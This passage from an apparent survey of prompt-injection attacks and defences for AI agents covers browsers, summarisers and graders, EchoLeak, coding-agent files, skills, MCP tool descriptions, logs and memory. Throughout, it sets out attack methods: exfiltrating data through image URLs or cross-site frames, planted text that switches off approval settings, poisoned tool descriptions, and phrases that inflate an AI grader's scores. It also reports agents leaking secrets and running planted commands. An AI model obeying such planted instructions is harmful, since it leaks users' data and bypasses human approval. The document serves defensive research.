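Browsers separate websites through the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's data. A hostile page therefore cannot read the bank account open in the next tab, but an agent that can read both pages may pass the account data to the hostile one.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with AI agents in January and February 2026. In their attack, a hostile page displays a sensitive site in a frame. When the user asks the agent to summarise the page, a planted instruction makes the agent include the frame's contents and enter the summary in a form that submits automatically to the attacker.

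The full attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents enough access for such an attack, but the researchers did not demonstrate a complete one on them. In those browsers, the protection between websites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The attack works only if the sensitive site lets other pages display it in a frame, which many sites forbid. A hostile advertisement could do the reverse and make the agent read the page around it.

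Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access, which made the agents safer but less useful. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues built such a defence, SOPGuard, in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026). It records which site each piece of data came from and asks the user before the agent writes that data to another site. The five browsers they tested often moved data between sites without permission, sometimes with no attacker involved. Adding SOPGuard to one of them, BrowserOS, prevented every violation in their benchmark and increased running time by about 2% to 6%.

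Zverev and colleagues object that this rule blocks legitimate tasks and misses some attacks. For example, it would stop an agent from copying laptop specifications from several shops into a user's notes app. It would not stop an attack that stays on one site, such as a planted review that could make the agent post the user's address in a public comment on the same shop. In the SPIDES test, between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because many of those attacks were of kinds SOPGuard was not built to stop, but it does show that separating websites is not enough to protect an agent.

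### Chrome's critic and its limits on sites

Google combines several of these ideas in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, accepts that the main model, which reads web pages, is vulnerable to planted instructions. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, therefore checks each action the main model proposes. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, so a web page cannot directly instruct it. If the critic rejects an action, the main model has to plan again, and after repeated failures the agent can return control to the user.

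The critic would probably reject an email to a stranger during the earbud purchase. It would have much more trouble catching a purchase influenced by a fake review, because the user asked for the earbuds and the critic cannot see why the agent decided to buy them.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent may use for each task. The full design has one set of sites the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. A separate component that sees no untrusted page content decides whether a site is relevant. Chrome hides embedded frames that come from unrelated sites, so the agent would not see most advertisements, and this should stop many fake cookie notices of the kind that Foerster and colleagues used. Chrome also lets the model open an address it has written itself only if that address is already public, because an invented address could contain stolen data.

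The first release tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act, so it did not enforce the separate read-only set.

Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent also tries to pause before making a purchase or payment or sending a message, but that check relies partly on models recognising the action. Parker gives no attack success rates for these measures, so it is unclear how much protection each one provides.

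When it launched in August 2025, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension gave users more direct control over sites by letting them grant or withdraw access to each one. Claude also asked before high-risk actions, such as buying something or sharing personal data. If a user grants access to a shop's site, Claude can still read the reviews that strangers post there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against the extension because it has powerful abilities, such as running its own JavaScript in web pages.

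### Detecting attacks before the next click

Chrome and Claude also scan pages for planted instructions. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a detector works and how often it fails. Perplexity, which makes Comet, hosts BrowseSafe's model and data. The US National Science Foundation supported two of the researchers.

One prompt-injection benchmark is based on usage data from a browser agent with millions of users. It contains 14,719 pages with realistic HTML. Both hostile and harmless pages include features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, so a detector that flags everything hidden would also flag harmless pages.

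BrowseSafe splits a long page into pieces, checks them at the same time and flags the page if any piece looks hostile. It runs while the agent plans its next step, which hides much of the delay. If it raises an alarm, the harness replaces the page with a notice that omits the attacker's text. These are the results for BrowseSafe and three other detectors:

| Detector | Hostile pages caught | Alarms that were correct | Typical delay |
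|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 22.1% | 98.3% | 0.19 s |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 79.2% | 93.0% | About 2 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, largest reasoning allowance | 80.1% | 93.5% | 23–36 s |
| BrowseSafe | 84.1% | 97.8% | Under 1 s |

BrowseSafe had an advantage because it was the only one trained on this benchmark, and its developers say most of the others would match or beat it with the same training. The figures in the third column would also be far lower in ordinary browsing, where hostile pages are rare.

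The detector missed about one hostile page in six, even though the attacks were fixed. Its F1 score, which combines the second and third columns, was 0.904 in the main test. The score rose to 0.935 on unfamiliar websites but fell to 0.788 when attackers hid text in kinds of places left out of the training data. The drop matters more because an attacker can choose where to put the text. BrowseSafe is useful as one layer of protection, but it catches too few attacks to be the only one.

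### Claude's results in the browser

WASP, a benchmark that Ivan Evtimov and colleagues published in 2025, was an early public test of web agents. It planted instructions in Reddit comments and GitLab issues. Each ordinary task stayed within one website, and the attackers were regular users of that site, so WASP did not test hostile websites or the movement of data between sites. It is now mainly useful for comparison with older work. Nikolić and colleagues had to strengthen its attacks before using them to test their defence.

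Anthropic has published results from its own browser tests since August 2025. The percentages below are shares of attack attempts, and the 2026 figures are for models using extended thinking.

| Model and date | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome preview, August 2025 | 123 cases covering 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
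| Opus 4.8, 2026 | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.5% at first, 0.08% with newer safeguards |
| Sonnet 5, 2026 | The same 129 environments | 0.93% | 0% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | The same 129 environments | 3.70% | 0% |

Anthropic changed the test between the two results, so the increase from 8.0% to 31.5% does not show that Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.5. The 2026 test uses attacks by professional security testers and includes only environments in which the agent is certain to see the attack. Anthropic kept these environments out of training, and a program checks whether each attack worked. The agents read some of the attacks as text and others in screenshots.

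In this test, Anthropic's more capable models were not always more resistant. Anthropic reports that attacks on Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded 29.7% of the time, far more often than attacks on the smaller Sonnet 5. A model's attack success rate also does not always reflect how many environments it is vulnerable in. Opus 5's rate was about four times Sonnet 5's, but at least one attack succeeded in 11 environments for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5.

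Better safeguards account for much of the progress. In a November 2025 comparison by Anthropic, the safeguards from the extension's launch cut attack success against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones cut it to 1.4%.

Opus 5's zero was measured with auto mode on, which combines probes that look for planted instructions in incoming material with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder reported the result as near-immunity in Anthropic's own software, but the table doesn't show how well users are protected when they turn auto mode off. Anthropic says its Cowork product always uses the probes, even with auto mode off, but gives no browser results for the probes alone.

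Zero successes in 129 environments also does not rule out risk. If the environments were a random sample of the situations an agent might meet, up to about 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level. Ten attempts per environment is also a small number. VentureBeat reports that in an earlier desktop test of Opus 4.6 without safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic calls its browser test adaptive but does not describe anyone revising attacks specifically to get past auto mode.

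The results also omit how often the safeguards interrupt harmless tasks. Some people who tried Sonnet 5 inside Anthropic before its release found it too quick to suspect prompt injection.

Even with these limits, reducing the success rate to zero for attacks that beat Opus 4.8 almost a third of the time is real progress. The result strongly supports combining training with checks on both incoming pages and outgoing actions. It does not provide the kind of guarantee SPIDES offers, which holds even if the attacker controls the model's output. The table ends in July 2026, before Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced a more capable model, Claude Fable 5.1, that September.

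### Attacks through images

An image can contain readable instructions, such as words on an advertisement. SecPO's results suggest that models can learn to ignore these. An attacker can also alter an image's pixels in ways that a person doesn't notice but that change the model's output. Training on written instructions may not help with this, because the image contains no readable instruction for the model to ignore.

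Wang and colleagues describe WebInject, which uses a model's internal calculations to find changes to a web page's pixels that lead the agent to take an action the attacker has chosen. Zhang and colleagues cite a narrower attack, VWA-Adv, in which a barely altered product photo makes a shopping agent favour that product. This would be hard for Chrome's critic to catch, because the agent would still be buying the kind of product the user wanted.

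Foerster and colleagues attacked their own defence by altering the pixels of an advertisement so that the image-reading model returned the coordinates the attacker wanted, along with a plausible explanation. A second model compared this answer with the screenshot and the original instruction and accepted it, even when the researchers made the second model so strict that it rejected many harmless clicks. The altered pixels only had to fool the first model, because its answer then looked reasonable to the second.

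Such attacks usually require access to the model's internals, and changes that fool one model often fail on another. Agents with private models are therefore less exposed, though not necessarily safe. Untrusted Content Masking can hide both images and text in untrusted parts of the page, but the agent then cannot see a seller's product photos. BrowseSafe does not handle images. Anthropic's classifiers check for manipulated images, and its browser test includes screenshots, but Anthropic does not report separate results for images.

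### What would settle the question

Google has built a test environment that could provide much of the missing evidence. *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes thousands of simulated websites for testing Chrome's agent. The agent visits an ordinary web address, but a local program intercepts the request and serves the simulated site, which makes the model less likely to notice that it is being tested. Every run starts from the same state. Engineers can plant attacks at any step of a task, in text, images, screen-reader labels or tool results.

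Outside attackers who know Chrome's defences should be able to work in an environment like this. They could first take control of the main model's output, as Zverev and colleagues allowed in their test. The harm they could still do would show how much protection comes from the critic and the limits on sites, and how much depends on the model refusing. Next, they could attack the complete product with its default settings, using altered images and hundreds of revised attempts.

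The ordinary tasks should involve several logged-in sites and pages that change during the task. Real people should handle the approval requests. The results should include delays and unfinished tasks as well as successful attacks.

For agents that work from screenshots, developers could apply the same rules to clicks as to tool calls if software could reliably translate `click(640, 410)` into "buy Aurora Buds for £79" without trusting the model that read the screen, even when images have been altered. Foerster and colleagues leave this translation to future work. Until such translation is reliable, these agents have to rely mainly on training, detectors and limits on which sites and accounts they can reach.

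## What protects an agent whose only output is text?

A summariser, translator or grader makes no tool calls, so systems such as CaMeL and Progent have nothing to block. An attacker can still do harm through the text the agent produces:

- A person believes a false summary, such as one repeating the claim that the clerk approved the supplier's new bank account.
- A verdict changes, so that spam passes a filter or a weak paper gets a good review.
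- The text contains a link or image address that sends private data to the attacker when a browser displays it.
- Another agent reads the text and obeys an instruction in it.

Ordinary software can prevent most leaks through links and images and can keep many instructions from reaching the next agent, but it usually cannot check whether a summary is true or a grade is fair.

### Two early benchmarks

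Yi, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced the BIPIA benchmark in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* and tested 25 models on five tasks. Planted instructions succeeded 11.8% of the time on average and 19.7% in summarisation, where GPT-4's rate was 39%. The team also trained a defence that cut success to almost zero on BIPIA's own tests, but it did not transfer well. When Chen and colleagues compared it with StruQ, one simple attack from their test set succeeded against the BIPIA defence 54% of the time.

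*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark of attacks that replace one text task with another. For example, an article to be summarised may contain an instruction to classify a different message as spam. The benchmark pairs each of seven tasks with all seven, giving 49 combinations. Across ten models, the strongest attack scored an average of 0.62 out of 1 on the attacker's task. Larger models tended to be easier to hijack, probably because they followed instructions better.

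Rewording the prompt did little to protect summarisation. With GPT-4, the attack scored 0.75 without a defence and between 0.70 and 0.73 with delimiters, a warning, or a reminder of the task after the text. Paraphrasing the article first cut the attack's score to 0.16. But all four measures lowered the quality score of ordinary summaries from 0.38 to between 0.22 and 0.24. The models are old and the attacks were fixed in advance, so these figures are now useful mainly for comparing tasks.

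### Jatmo trains one model for one task

A company that summarises product reviews does not need a model that can also write code. Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023), in *Jatmo*, therefore proposed a separate model for each task. If P is the instruction and D is the text to process, the method works like this:

1. An ordinary model, the teacher, answers P + D for a few hundred harmless examples.
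2. The developer trains a base model, which has never learned to follow instructions, to produce the same answers from D alone.
3. The application sends the new model only D.

A planted instruction should then have no more effect than any other sentence in the review. If a developer has no examples, GPT-4 can generate them.

Piet and colleagues tested seven tasks, including translation, sentiment analysis and summarising code. Output quality stayed within 2% of that of the teacher model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. The best attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of cases, compared with 87% against the teacher. But an attack counted as a success only if the model printed the attacker's chosen word and nothing else, so the test did not measure whether a planted review could slant a summary.

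In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) retested the method on three small models trained to summarise beauty-product reviews. They attacked each model with 144 prompts made by combining and varying earlier ones. The average success rate was 10% and 11% for two of the models and 25% for the third, compared with 100% for a GPT-3.5-Turbo trained on the same reviews. Successful attacks included instructions in other languages and words associated with programming. Base models may acquire some tendency to follow instructions from the many tutorials and how-to guides in their training data.

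The better summarisers were easier to hijack, but with only four models this is weak evidence of a general trade-off. The quality comparison also favoured GPT-3.5-Turbo, because GPT-3.5 had written the reference summaries.

Jatmo needs a new model for every instruction, so it can't protect a general assistant. StruQ, a later defence from some of the same researchers, doesn't have this restriction.

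### What a fixed format limits

A developer can also restrict what the model may output. If a field has k permitted labels, each answer can convey at most

log₂ k bits

A choice among five labels can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per item. A free-text summary can carry far more. Even if an attacker could choose between only two words at each position, a 100-word summary could carry 100 bits, and the real choice of words is far wider.

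One label from a short list cannot contain a web address, an instruction for another agent, or a ten-digit account number. The account number takes about 33 bits, while one label from a list of five carries about 2.3. An attacker who submitted 15 items and saw all the labels could in principle extract the number, because 15 labels carry about 35 bits. The protection therefore depends on the number of items as well as the number of labels, and on whether outsiders can see the results.

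But the number of bits does not measure the harm, because changing a single label can give an attacker everything they wanted, as when a job applicant turns "reject" into "interview".

One of Liu and colleagues' defences raises an alarm if the answer is not valid for the task. It missed every attack on summarisation and grammar correction, where almost any text is valid, but only 15% to 17% of attacks on the five classification tasks. Nearly all of those misses came from the one in seven pairings (14%) where the attacker wanted the same kind of label as the user, so a hijacked answer still looked valid. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) describes the same weakness in multiple-choice exams, where text hidden in the exam file leads the model to pick a wrong but permitted option.

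A fixed format may even make the choice of label worse. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) studied a model that helps security staff read computer logs. Attackers write parts of these logs, because a server records the web addresses and usernames they try. For each test, the researchers planted text in 120 malicious log entries and gave the entries to GPT-4o-mini, which had no tools. One attack forged a note from a security administrator, and another imitated the end of the log followed by a verdict.

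| Defence | Forged note: malicious entry labelled benign | Fake ending: misleading summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% |
| Tags around each field, with a warning | 15% | 75% |
| Tags and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% |
| Tags and a fixed set of outputs | 33% | 38% |

A third of the forged notes still worked when the model could choose only from a fixed set of three labels, or about 1.6 bits of output. That is about twice the rate with tags alone, and chance would not easily explain the difference. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has few options, its deference to the supposed administrator more easily tips the decision towards "benign". Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label, so a company that tested only those would have thought its system safe. These results come from one small model tested on artificial logs.

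A format also stops limiting the attacker if it includes a free-text field for reasons. A developer can show those reasons to a person but pass only the label to other software.

### Reading each document alone

When one model reads ten product reviews together, a single planted review can make it report that all ten are negative. Suppose instead that a separate copy of the model rates each review from 1 to 5, and ordinary code averages the ratings. One planted review can then move the average by at most

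(5 − 1) / 10 = 0.4

With 100 reviews the limit is 0.04, although an attacker who posts many reviews can still move the average a long way.

Reading each review separately works less well if the user wants a written summary, because a model must then combine free text from several reviews. Code can instead count the answers to fixed questions, such as whether each reviewer mentions a faulty battery, but it will miss any problem the developer did not think to ask about. Separate reading also does little to protect a model that grades applicants or students, since anyone who injects instructions there mostly wants to change their own result.

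### Hidden instructions for AI reviewers and graders

In July 2025, 18 manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) sorts these instructions into four types, from simple requests for praise to detailed evaluation frameworks. One excuse was that the text was a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The paper rejects this because the instructions consistently favoured the manuscripts' own authors, even though a neutral instruction would catch such reviewers just as well.

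It is less clear that such prompts work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test of a prompt like those in the real manuscripts. The researchers added it to two papers rejected by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and used GPT-4o to review them five times. The reviews still mentioned weaknesses, and they were very positive even without the hidden text. Counting favourable reviews without this comparison would have made the attack appear highly successful.

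Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had far more success in *Give a Positive Review Only*. They tried a fixed instruction and one refined against a simulated reviewer, and both often got full scores from the leading models of the time. Success evidently depends heavily on the wording and the reviewing model, and authors who can run a similar reviewer themselves can refine their instruction before they submit.

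Students can do the same with automatic graders. In *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), an attacker model searches for one ending that raises the grade of any answer it is attached to. The model is not allowed to answer the exam questions, and it revises the ending after seeing the grades. A student who found such an ending could share it with the whole class. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that short phrases like this reliably inflate scores whatever the quality of the text. It also covers a comparison of four attacks on five models. Changing the grader's own prompt worked better than planting text in the submission, by 15 percentage points on average, but students and authors can normally only plant text.

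Hidden text is the easier part to remove. A conference can compare the text that software extracts from a PDF with the text visible on the page. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) describes a detector that treats any mismatch as a sign of hidden content and then checks that content for instructions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes converting every grant application to a standard form before the model reads it and recording attempted injections as part of the evaluation.

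Neither method helps when the misleading text is visible and contains no instruction. *When AI reviews science* (2026) reports that confident wording alone can sway an AI reviewer. But according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), when Thornton planted comments stating that code had already passed an audit, the verdicts of eight code-review models did not change significantly. The comments may have failed because a model can check them against the code beside them, whereas it cannot rerun a paper's experiments.

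### Linking each sentence to its source

A summariser can attach a source to every sentence, and ordinary code can check that the quoted passage exists. This doesn't keep false claims out of the summary, but it lets the reader see where they came from. For example, if a colleague covering for the clerk reads that the clerk has approved a new bank account, but the linked source is the supplier's own email, the colleague has good reason to question the claim.

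Code cannot easily check whether a sentence follows from the passage it cites, and it has nothing to check when the model leaves something out. Omission was a large part of the problem in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. The fake log ending rarely made the model call an entry benign outright. More often, the model left the attack out of its summary, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite specific fields for any benign verdict and that a person review the verdict before anyone drops the case, but they did not test this. Listing the passages that no sentence cites would expose some omissions, though most passages in a long document go uncited.

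### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal this material by sending one email. Ravia (2025) explains the attack, EchoLeak, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

The email covered several common office topics, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it when the employee later asked about one of them. The email's instructions made Copilot take the most sensitive information available and put it in the web address of an image in its answer. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent the address, and the information in it, to the attacker. Copilot had only written an answer, but displaying it leaked the information without the employee clicking anything.

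Three safeguards should have stopped this:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for planted instructions | The email was worded as if for its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Software that removes external links from answers | It missed a less common way of writing links and images |
| A list of sites from which the browser may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch other addresses on request |

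The email also included an instruction never to mention it, so Copilot did not list it as a source. A harness that relies on the model to name its sources would miss the email, so the harness should keep its own record of what the model read.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before its public disclosure in June, and customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. They worked from public accounts and did not test the fix or the other defences they recommend.

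Copilot had leaked data this way before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack that hid inbox data in a link as invisible characters and required the user to click it. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in its Q assistant more simply, by no longer displaying links. Microsoft has since fixed other flaws that let attackers extract information from Copilot, including one described in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) that also required user action.

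The safest way to display a model's output is as plain text, with no images from other servers. If users need links, the harness can build them from its own list of retrieved documents, so the model never writes an address. A list of permitted sites is weaker, because the developer has to know whether any of them will forward a request elsewhere.

Reddy and Gujral also recommend keeping outside email away from internal files unless the user asks for both. The agent would then have had no internal files to leak when it read the planted email. But an employee who asked about a project would not hear about the supplier's latest message unless they remembered to ask for outside email too.

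### What carries over to agents with tools

Fixed formats and separate reading carry over well to text-only agents, as FIDES and AgentSys show, but with the same limits. When one agent needs a free-text summary from another, the harness should treat the summary as untrusted, however trustworthy the summariser is. Source links are also useful in approval prompts.

A Jatmo model cannot run a general agent, because its instructions would change with every request. It could still serve as the quarantined reader for a task that never changes, such as extracting the total from an invoice.

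Safe display is necessary for any agent that shows its output in a browser, but it is not enough if the agent can make web requests itself. In ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search the user's inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The researchers reported that the attack worked in every repeated test. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so nothing in the user's browser could have blocked it. An agent like this also needs a check on outgoing requests, such as OpenAI's Safe Url.

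### Testing what readers do

Leaks are fairly easy to test for, since a request carrying private data is either sent or not, but false summaries are harder. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) makes a useful start by testing webpage summarisation with 100 different injections from real web pages. The researchers checked by hand whether the model followed the injection instead of summarising the page. A summary that stayed on topic but favoured the attacker could pass that check.

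A better test would measure what readers decide. People could read summaries of emails, job applications or papers, then choose whether to pay, hire or accept. The same documents would be summarised with and without planted text, and only some of the summaries would include source links. The planted text should include false claims as well as instructions, and attackers should be able to practise on a copy of the system. If source links brought the number of bad decisions close to the number without an attack, they would be worth the extra reading.

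Researchers could use the same documents to test whether forcing a model to choose a label makes it easier to mislead, by running one current model with two labels, five labels and free text. Jatmo is also worth retesting with a larger base model and against attackers who want to slant a summary rather than make the model print a single word.

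## Can trust be assigned when files, tools and memory are meant to instruct the agent?

A coding agent that ignored every instruction in outside text would not know how to build its project. The README gives the build command, and a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md sets rules for agents. Tool descriptions explain how to use each tool, stored memory carries earlier decisions, and other agents send requests. Defences that teach a model to ignore instructions in data, such as Meta SecAlign, cannot separate good instructions from bad ones in these channels. OpenAI barred its automated attacker, GPT-Red, from altering files like AGENTS.md, so GPT-5.6's results against GPT-Red are a poor guide to how it handles a poisoned file of that kind.

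*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites a finding that 90.6% of repositories configured for coding agents include instruction files. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 85.4% of projects use them to set rules for the agent's workflow. Their benefit is less clear. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* also cites tests in which they did not significantly improve task success and raised running costs by more than 20%, while *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites others in which they helped. Some teams could probably do without instruction files, but an agent still has to follow the build files.

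### Repository files and issues

An attacker can change a project's files by proposing a change in a pull request or by taking over a contributor's account. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted secret-stealing code in the build and test files of 20 real projects, then gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary tasks in them. Over 1,920 runs, the code stole the secret 45.5% of the time when Codex was asked to run the tests, 24.9% when asked to install and build the project, 14.8% when asked to add a feature and 8.6% when asked to fix a bug.

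Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce the thefts, often because the warning came after the code had run. Training a model to ignore planted instructions would not help much here either, because the user had asked the agent to run the tests.

On a public repository, strangers can also post issues (bug reports and requests). GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes an issue that made Copilot, the coding assistant in Microsoft's VS Code editor, read the user's access token and send it to an outside site. The editor should have asked the user first, but it used text patterns to recognise trusted sites, and the attacker's address matched one of the patterns.

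A more serious flaw, CVE-2025-53773, let planted text remove the approval step. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that Copilot could edit project files without asking, including one with a setting that turned off all approvals. Text planted in source code, a web page or an issue could make Copilot change that setting and then run any command on the developer's computer. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8 out of 10.

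The security researcher behind Embrace The Red reported the flaw in June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it that August. GitHub says VS Code no longer lets the agent edit files outside the open project, and it announced that edits to sensitive files, such as configuration, would require confirmation. An agent should never be able to change its own permissions, and software can enforce that rule without working out who wrote the text. Embrace The Red warns that developers who run several agents also have to stop each one from editing the others' settings.

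### Skill files

A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that teaches an agent a job, such as making presentations. Users often install skills that strangers wrote. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that a filter that looks for instructions in data is useless for skills, because they consist entirely of instructions.

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) paired planted instructions with ordinary tasks in 202 combinations. Some instructions were plainly harmful, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals. Their success rates in single attempts ranged from 8.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini). Whether other instructions were harmful depended on context. One told the agent to back up every edited presentation to an outside server, which is theft unless the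 company runs the server. With no company policy to consult, agents carried out between 41% and 79% of the context-dependent instructions.

A policy in the system prompt that forbade the action cut the average attack success rate across three models from 46.8% to 26.1%. But the harness also loads each skill's short description into the system prompt, and when the attacker controlled one sentence of that description, the success rate under the policy rose to 43.7%. Hiding the harmful step in a script also helped the attacker, because agents often ran scripts without reading them.

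Schmotz and colleagues also asked language models to screen skills before installation. The models approved 88% to 99% of the clean skills and caught most of the planted instructions, but many models also rejected skills whose unusual step the company had authorised. These agents are now several generations old, but newer models would have the same difficulty with the backup server, because nothing in the skill shows who owns it.

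### Tool descriptions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. A tool provider runs a server, which sends the agent's harness a list of tools with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it expects. The harness puts this list into the model's context so that the model can call the tools. An attacker who runs a server can therefore plant instructions in a description. *MCPTox* (2025) distinguishes this from an injection in a tool's output, which reaches the model only after the agent has used the tool. A poisoned description can make the agent misuse a different, trustworthy tool.

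Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, connected agents to one honest server and one malicious one, and gave them access to a secret file. They ran 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 setups, most of which were popular frameworks for building agents. Of these attacks, 22.9% succeeded. In about an eighth of the successful attacks, the researchers' server confirmed that it had received the secret. In most of the rest, the agent made the harmful call, but the tool was a dummy that sent nothing.

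The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the 12 setups had rates between 23% and 26%. None of the frameworks deliberately checks descriptions. Pydantic AI did better by accident, because it rejects a tool with the same name as an existing one. In four of the ten attacks that worked on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

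The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) requires the user's consent before any tool call but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organisations, all of which rejected the reports. For now, protection depends mainly on which model a company uses.

### Cloud logs

Companies use agents to read error logs and repair faults. When a user's input causes an error, the software often copies that input into the log, so a stranger can write there without special access. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted 32 commands in realistic logs, wording many of the commands as official repair steps, and tried each command five times on eight models. The harness intercepted the commands, so none ran.

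| Model | Tried the planted command, told to fix problems | Tried it, told only to report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures count only exact copies of the planted command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied one but proposed some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials. Even without an attacker, Llama proposed dangerous commands for 44% of harmless logs, some of which described repairs that staff had already made.

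Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text outside a log. Logs are full of technical commands, so an injected command is hard to distinguish from the rest.

### Memory and messages from other agents

Stored memory lets a planted claim take effect weeks later, when the original document is no longer in view. Chu's survey of 116 papers cites MINJA, an attack in which someone who could only send the agent ordinary queries got false records into its memory 98.2% of the time. That figure doesn't measure the harm the records later caused. The survey found no benchmark for attacks that develop across sessions, so nobody can yet compare defences on this channel.

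Another agent can also change its approach as the conversation goes on. In *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), a user's assistant planned a trip, bought a home or arranged insurance with a service provider's agent. The provider's agent made 864 attempts to extract private details or get the assistant to act against the user's wishes. In one case, it argued that cancelling the user's medical appointments would reduce stress during the house hunt. Averaged over the three kinds of task, GPT-5 gave up private details in 84.7% of privacy attacks and did what the attacker wanted in 60.4% of the others. The corresponding rates for Claude Sonnet 4 were 72.9% and 10.7%.

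The assistant cannot ignore the other agent, because it needs that agent's prices, dates and conditions. The assistants in this test also could not check the other agent's claims against a trusted source.

### What the defences stop

A sandbox limits the harm an instruction can do, whether or not the instruction is trustworthy, by giving the agent only the files the job needs and access to only certain sites. GitHub recommends containers or cloud machines for this, and *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex uses the operating system's own sandbox. If the agents in *Beyond the Payload* had been able to reach only a package registry, the stolen secrets could not have gone to the attacker's server. But a sandbox does not check the code the agent writes. If a planted instruction makes the agent write a backdoor, the backdoor reaches the product when a developer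 accepts the change.

Signing prevents a server from showing a harmless tool description at approval and replacing it later. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each tool's definition and asking for approval again if it changes. This does not protect against a description that was harmful from the start. A reviewer may not see the harmful part, because a description can contain characters that the model receives but the approval window does not display (*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, 2026). Automatic review also misses many attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner rejected only 20 of their 45 attacks, along with 7.2% of harmless descriptions.

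Tools can also carry labels such as "read-only", which some harnesses use to decide when to ask for approval, but a malicious server can mislabel its tools. The protocol's maintainers therefore recommend sandboxing or network controls wherever a developer needs a guarantee (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Software can also test whether an instruction asks for more access than the job requires. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, do this for instruction files in four steps:

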